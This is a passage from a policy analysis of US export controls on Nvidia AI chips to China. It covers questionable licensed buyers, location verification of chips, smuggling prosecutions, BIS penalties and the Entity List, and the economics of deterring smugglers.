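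Chinese law makes honest reporting even harder, because companies must assist military and security organisations. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, for instance, requires them to support state intelligence work. A cloud company could get into trouble in China for disclosing a military customer to Nvidia, and would run little risk of being caught if it hid the customer instead.

A company's ownership is also a poor guide to whether it works for the military. CNAS cites a CSET study in which nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won more than one AI-related contract from the PLA were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. Such a company could train a model on licensed chips for ordinary customers and later sell it to the military. The certification covers access to the chips, so it might not prevent this.

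CNAS's judgement is harsher than the evidence requires in one respect. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can punish it for a false certification even if it cannot punish the Chinese buyer. That gives Nvidia a reason to avoid obviously unsuitable customers.

But prosecutors may have to show what the company knew. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Jensen Huang admitted to Congress, after 11 hours of questioning, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He says Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company. US export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is hard to prove without such documents.

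### New Matrix and the other approved buyers

In an investigation published on 7 November 2026, the New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200 chips into AI servers. At the address, in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, the newspaper found "a hollow gray shell with wires dangling from the ceiling". The building's directory did not include New Matrix, and the park's property managers had no record of it (summarised in Times of AI's *NYT*, 2026). *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) adds that the newspaper found almost no evidence online that the company operated in China.

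Corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies linked with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, and its founder, Li Bin. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

New Matrix was the second such case. In September the New York Times had reported that Maginfra, another company approved to handle H200s, had an office that seemed unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Two more approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. The newspaper's sources said roughly two dozen companies had approval to buy or handle H200s, so these four are about a sixth of the total. The others include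 Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business.

None of this proves that anyone diverted chips. A company may work somewhere other than its registered address, and a link between its owners and a listed firm does not automatically put the company on the Entity List. It is unclear whether New Matrix has received any H200s. Still, an empty office is a bigger problem for a company that assembles servers than for one that runs them, because an assembler normally passes its servers on to a customer, and BIS also has to know who that customer is.

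BIS replied that it carefully reviewed every application for national security risks, had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025, and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said it would be senseless for China's armed forces to rely on American technology, and pointed to the Chinese government's tight limits on H200 imports.

Neither reply explains how New Matrix passed the review. Penalties and new staff may improve enforcement, but they do not show that anyone had checked this company. Rizzo's point about dependence is a reasonable argument about what the Chinese military should want, but a university that does military research had bought two H200s the month before. China's import limits reduce the number of chips that can be diverted, but Chinese officials do not set those limits to keep chips from their own military.

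Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms. Visiting the listed address would have been an easy first check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, sent inspectors to customers elsewhere in Asia and telephoned them to find out whether their businesses were genuine, then cut its list of authorised customers.

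### What has happened since

On 12 November the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, announced an investigation into the licences and the 25 per cent tariff. In their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they asked Lutnick to preserve all records about the approvals. They described "a profound lack of due diligence", but their evidence about the empty offices comes from the New York Times. As members of the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own.

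A week later, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says two of them reported that he had told staff to approve some exports despite objections from other departments. If they are right, BIS approved some sales that officials had doubts about, and better information about buyers would not have been enough to stop those sales.

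The Megaspeed case suggests the same problem exists outside the licensing system. The Republican senator Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick in October 2025 to ask for an investigation, citing a report that the company's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty and that controlled chips were still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 13 months later. In a letter, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the committee's senior Democrat accuses the Commerce Department of resisting months of warnings about the company from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

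### What location verification could add

CNAS suggests that BIS could require exported chips to prove where they are. One way is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows that the answer came from that particular chip.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.

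Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Beijing queries a chip and gets an answer within two milliseconds, the signal took at most one millisecond each way, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. An answer from Xi'an, about 900 kilometres away, would take at least nine milliseconds. A buyer can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

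BIS could use this method to notice when a chip sold to a company in Beijing had moved to another part of the country, then ask for an explanation or send an inspector. A chip that stopped responding would also deserve attention, though the owner might only have switched it off or disconnected it from the internet. The method would reveal little about the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, because chips in storage have no power.

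Precise results would probably require servers inside China. Seoul is about 950 kilometres from Beijing, and signals take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. An answer that reached Seoul after 30 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Beijing and Xi'an. The Chinese government would therefore have to tolerate a network of servers that reported to an American company or agency. Its internet regulator has already objected to the possibility that Nvidia's chips might reveal their location.

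Verifying a chip's location also doesn't identify who is using it. A military laboratory could rent H200s in an approved data centre without anyone moving them, and CNAS considers it "virtually impossible" to prevent such access even if location verification works. The method also wouldn't reliably detect a buyer's sale of its chips to another company nearby.

The January 2026 rule does not require location verification, so CNAS proposed adding it. BIS could have required it in individual licences, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any include it. Kessler described inspections to Congress as the safeguard.

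### What officials learn from a licensed sale

A licence records where a chip was sent, which gives investigators somewhere to start if it turns up elsewhere. In November 2026 a rack of Blackwell chips reportedly appeared at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a sample, under licence, in late 2025. How the rack reached China is unconfirmed. The licence evidently did not keep it in Malaysia, but investigators can ask what happened to it there.

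Smuggled chips often leave a sales record too, because smugglers may use a front company to buy them from a legitimate supplier. But officials have to suspect the company before they know which records to request. In the Megaspeed case, the government requested Nvidia's sales records only after the investigation began. With a licensed sale, BIS has the buyer's name and order size in advance.

The New Matrix investigation depended on this information. Reporters could look for the company's office because BIS had approved a company with a name and address. If the same owners had bought smuggled chips, perhaps nobody would have known to look for them. BIS had the name months before the reporters did and could have used the same public records to trace the owners.

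The advantage shrinks after delivery. Without inspections or location reports, BIS knows who first received a licensed chip but not where it is now. It may never learn who uses the chip over the internet.

So far, this knowledge also covers only a small part of the computing power China has obtained from the United States. By Grunewald's and Epoch AI's estimates, China has received about 16 H100e of smuggled chips for each licensed H200 on the mainland. Licensed sales keep untraced chips out only when buyers take licensed chips instead of smuggled ones. Otherwise, they add to China's computing power, although BIS knows at least the first buyer of the licensed chips.

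## Do licensed sales weaken enforcement of the remaining controls?

Licensed sales have given accused smugglers a new argument in court, but its only success so far is an order that the judge soon withdrew. US prosecutors have brought more cases since the H200 decision of December 2025, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double the enforcement budget. Enforcement has weakened in other ways. BIS went at least nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, and insiders accuse Commerce Department leaders of obstructing smuggling investigations. These problems seem to result more from trade talks with China and the department's management than from the chip sales.

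### What deters a smuggler

A smuggler who thinks only about money will send a shipment if:

M > p × F

M is the smuggler's margin, the sale price minus the cost of buying and moving the chips. The chance that the authorities catch and punish the smuggler is p, and the penalty is F, which includes prison, valued at what the smuggler would pay to avoid it.

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that such fines were too low to deter smugglers.

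Fines deter even less when grey-market prices are high. The smuggler in the earlier example paid $300,000 for a B200 server in mid-2025, spent $70,000 moving it and sold it for $450,000. The margin was $80,000 and the maximum fine was $900,000, so if the fine was the only penalty, smuggling paid as long as the chance of punishment was below 9 per cent. By November 2026 a B300 server cost about $2.8 million in China. If buying and moving it cost $800,000, the margin was $2 million and the maximum fine was $5.6 million, so smuggling paid as long as the chance of punishment was below 36 per cent. Tighter enforcement probably caused much of the price rise, and so increased the reward for smugglers who could still get chips through.

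Many smugglers would never pay such a fine. The US attorney in Houston called one smuggling company a shell with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). A violation also carries up to 20 years in prison, which is a greater threat, but only to people the United States can arrest.

Licensed sales could lower all three quantities. M falls if customers switch to legal chips and smugglers have to cut their prices. But p may also fall if jurors hesitate to convict someone for exporting a chip that the president has approved for sale, or if other governments see less reason to help. Judges might also pass lighter sentences, which would lower F.

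### The Houston case

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, led to the only prosecution in which a defendant is known to have used the policy change. The Wire China describes the scheme from court documents. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through a shell company. Hsu told Lenovo the first batch was for an American customer, but a courier flew it to Hong Kong via Singapore. BIS agents stopped the next shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

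The group then switched to warehouses around New York. Investigators say workers there covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, before the chips left for Canada as "adapters". In May, after a tip, BIS agents removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and wired a $1 million ransom to a government-controlled account.

Hsu and the shell company had pleaded guilty two months before the announcement, according to the Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors accuse Gong of organising the relabelling and Yuan of sending a team to inspect the chips before the ransom payment.

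Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* dates the announcement of the charges to a day after Trump approved H200 sales, but Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Trump posted the decision online a few hours after the charges. Prosecutors therefore did not knowingly announce a case against people for trading in a chip the president had just approved.

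Lawyers for one of the two men asked for records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China, arguing that the records might help prove his innocence. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material on the relaxed policy. Hoyt reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. He had also indicated that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors refused. The department replied that the communications were privileged.

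The defence lost this advantage after only a couple of weeks. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt decided that prosecutors had already met their obligations without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The same order delayed the trial, and the judge's chambers gave no new date.

The policy change has little bearing on whether the defendants are guilty. Exporting an H200 to China required a licence throughout the alleged scheme, and still does. The scheme ended about six months before Trump's announcement, so nobody involved could have relied on it. The false labels suggest the people who ordered them knew the exports were illegal. A jury may still find the government's position confusing. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors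 might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that Trump's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

Future defendants may have a stronger version of this argument. Prosecutors in a criminal export case generally have to prove that the violation was wilful, and someone who shipped H200s in 2026 could say that news of the approvals led them to think the exports were legal. This would be more believable from a small reseller with accurate paperwork than from someone who renamed the chips and lied about the customer.

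Prosecutors in Tampa faced the same question over a smaller case. Their defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s through Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. Agents stopped another 50 H200s. In FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports*, US attorney Greg Kehoe answered that a licensed sale differs from smuggling because the exporter discloses who will receive the chips. The legal distinction is sound, but it would be more persuasive if BIS had more carefully checked the buyers it approved.

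Prison sentences may also be weak evidence of the sales' effect. Hsu faces up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export violations, but he could receive a reduced sentence because he has agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

### New prosecutions since the H200 decision

The largest case came in March 2026, three months after the decision, when prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, who had managed its Taiwanese business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

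Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. American prison sentences may do little to deter people in Chang's position, including many of those who move chips through Asia.

The indictment also describes how the group allegedly deceived inspectors. In August 2025 Supermicro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's sites, but prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real machines had gone to China. On 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. This happened outside China, and American officials can inspect much less freely inside the country.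 Inspectors of licensed H200s would need to switch the machines on as well as count them and read their labels.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added a third defendant to the charges against Liaw and Chang. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the defendant, a Chinese electronics executive, allegedly diverted servers while working on behalf of Megaspeed, which BIS had blacklisted the month before. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) identifies the executive as Shuwei Shao and says more than 1,000 servers were involved. Megaspeed has denied smuggling. If prosecutors prove the charge, the case will support the higher estimates of smuggling.

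In another case, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles in October. The indictment alleges that the owner smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Dennis counts eleven people charged between November 2025 and the end of November 2026, in four cases involving about $974 million.

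Prosecutors still treat chip smuggling as a serious crime. But most of the shipments in the Houston and Supermicro cases took place before the H200 decision, and investigators had begun some of their work by then. If licensed sales have made investigators less likely to open new cases, the effect may not appear in the courts until 2027.

Other governments have also continued to act against smuggling. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. Malaysian customs officers seized shipments in June and October. Most of the equipment whose model is known is from the Blackwell generation, which the United States still refuses to license. Taiwan and Malaysia may be less willing to spend police time on H200s.

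### What the record penalties were for

*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) gives the figures that officials most often cite as proof of stronger enforcement. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. By July 2026 it had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

Little of this money seems to have come from AI chip cases. These are the civil penalties that Kessler and Peters named:

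| Company | Penalty | What the case was about |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Machines for making chips |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Software for designing chips |
| Bosch | $36 million | Microelectronics and car software |
| Exyte Management | $1.5 million | Transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List |

BIS announced the largest penalty, the Applied Materials settlement, in February 2026, so it does not belong in the 2025 total. Neither official gave a full breakdown of the $324 million, so some of it may have concerned AI chips. Peters put criminal and administrative penalties for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, at $192 million.

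A few settlements can greatly change BIS's annual penalty totals. The Applied Materials penalty alone was almost 16 times the total BIS imposed in 2024, and such a case may take years to settle. Annual penalties are therefore a poor measure of BIS's enforcement effort in a given year.

The penalties against Applied Materials and Cadence are a poor measure of the risk to chip smugglers. Both are large American companies with assets to protect and future exports to lose. A heavy fine should make firms like these more careful, and may encourage a server maker to check its customers. But it does little to deter the owner of a shell company, who has much more to fear from an arrest or the seizure of a shipment.

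### The Entity List and the stalled investigations

Smugglers can replace a company on the BIS Entity List with a new one, so American suppliers need the list to be current. BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out in a letter that BIS had added none between 9 October 2025 and the end of July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited a Reuters report that the government had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks.

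The freeze made smuggling easier, because a supplier could sell to a company that officials already distrusted. It ended by November 2026, when BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies.

The H200 decision cannot have started the freeze, because the last additions came two months before it. Trade talks are a more likely cause. In November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports. The rule had extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms owned. Lutnick had already linked the H20 licences to rare earths that summer. The Trump administration was using both chip sales and enforcement rules to get concessions from China, so sales and weaker enforcement could occur together without one causing the other.

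The suspension also mattered for licensed sales. Several companies that BIS approved to handle H200s have owners with links to blacklisted firms. The suspended rule would have given officials a firmer basis for refusing any company that a blacklisted firm owned outright.

Warren also noted that BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, without replacing it, and that Politico reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers on China. She quoted reporting that the resulting gaps "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing". The wording is cautious, and chips that get through a gap in the rules may have been exported legally, so this is evidence of weaker controls more than of weaker enforcement.

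Another complaint in the letter is that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, although Kessler reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 applications faster. Slow licensing hurts exporters but does not directly help smugglers.

A more serious accusation came in December 2026, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Commerce Department investigators had turned to the FBI after Nvidia smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", in the words of one source. If the insiders are right, decisions at the top of the department lowered p further than investigators' lack of time alone would have.

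The allegation also suggests how sales could weaken enforcement. The department both approves exports and investigates illegal ones, so leaders who want the sales to succeed may not welcome an investigation that embarrasses the seller or threatens a deal with China. The insiders' account fits this motive but does not prove it. The new charges against Shao show that at least some investigations reached the courts.

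### Requests for more money and new powers

The administration has not treated licensed sales as a reason to spend less on enforcement. BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and $122 million in 2026. In July 2026, six months after BIS had opened the way for H200 licences, Kessler asked Congress for $301 million for 2027, which would increase positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Peters described the 2026 request as a 123 per cent increase, which would have brought the unit to about $194 million if measured from the 2025 budget. On that basis, Congress provided roughly a third of the requested increase.

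The request for a bigger budget suggests that officials did not expect legal H200 sales to make smuggling unprofitable soon, although an agency head has an obvious interest in asking for more money and a request commits the administration to little. Kessler told the committee that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The servers traced to China in the Supermicro indictment alone were worth $510 million, more than four times the unit's annual budget.

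Tariffs on the sales could easily pay for the increase. A 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October would bring in up to $600 million, more than three times the extra $179 million Kessler wanted for a year. But tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, so BIS receives the money only if Congress votes for it.

Licensed sales also give BIS more work, because someone has to check the buyers' ownership, inspect their servers and investigate when chips go missing. Kessler asked for 38 more positions in the unit that handles licensing, partly because its engineers decide whether a chip needed a licence, and prosecutors need that decision before they can bring a case. If H200 applications take up those engineers' time, smuggling cases may have to wait.

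The Houston agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse from someone who expected no reward. Grunewald told The Wire China that a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 would encourage more such tips, possibly by giving informants a share of the penalty. Peters invited Congress to raise the maximum fines and compared them with those for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction. A limit of that size would add little in large chip cases, because fines can already reach twice the value of the transaction, which is more than $1.2 million for three B200 servers.

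The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include location verification and exporters to report signs of diversion. Location verification would raise the chance of catching smugglers even where officials cannot visit, if the smugglers cannot disable it.

The AI Overwatch Act, still part of the defence bill negotiations in late November, would instead let Congress block licences. That might keep chips from poorly vetted buyers, but it would not catch smugglers. If Congress blocked licences often, more Chinese companies would also have no legal alternative to smuggling.

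### Do sales and enforcement work better together?

Enforcement makes licensed chips more attractive, because buyers will pay more for a chip that arrives reliably and comes with support when smuggled ones are scarce and might never turn up. Licensed sales can also help enforcement by limiting how far grey-market prices rise. Without a legal alternative, closing one smuggling route raises prices and makes the remaining routes more profitable. If companies could buy as many licensed H200s as they wanted, many would switch before grey-market prices rose very far.

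How much this would help depends on the customer. A complete licensed H200 server would cost about $299,000 by the earlier estimate. A B300 server does 8-bit arithmetic 2.3 times as fast, so a company that mainly needs fast 8-bit arithmetic should pay no more than about $680,000 for one. The smuggler in the November example spends $800,000 to buy and move each server, so would have to give up these customers.

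A developer who can use 4-bit arithmetic gets 6.8 times the speed and might still pay $2 million, which leaves the smuggler a margin of $1.2 million. With the largest fine at $4 million, smuggling would be profitable if the chance of punishment were below 30 per cent. That threshold is only slightly lower than the 36 per cent in November 2026. Licensed sales could therefore leave investigators with fewer smugglers to catch, but those who remained would be supplying the developers with the most advanced uses for the chips.

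As in the earlier B200 example, cutting enforcement would bring some of the other customers back to smugglers. If the cost of moving a server fell from $200,000 to $50,000, a smuggler who paid $600,000 for a B300 server could deliver it for $650,000, less than the $680,000 it is worth to a company using 8-bit arithmetic.

China's import limits have prevented a real trial of licensed sales combined with enforcement, because few buyers could switch to licensed chips. Large licensed sales would add far more computing power than they displaced, even if they made smugglers easier to deter. The United States could get part of the benefit without adding that computing power by spending more on enforcement alone. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that eliminating all smuggling would not be cost-effective. But if BIS has more leads than its investigators can follow,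 as Kessler says, it is far from the point where more enforcement would stop being cost-effective.
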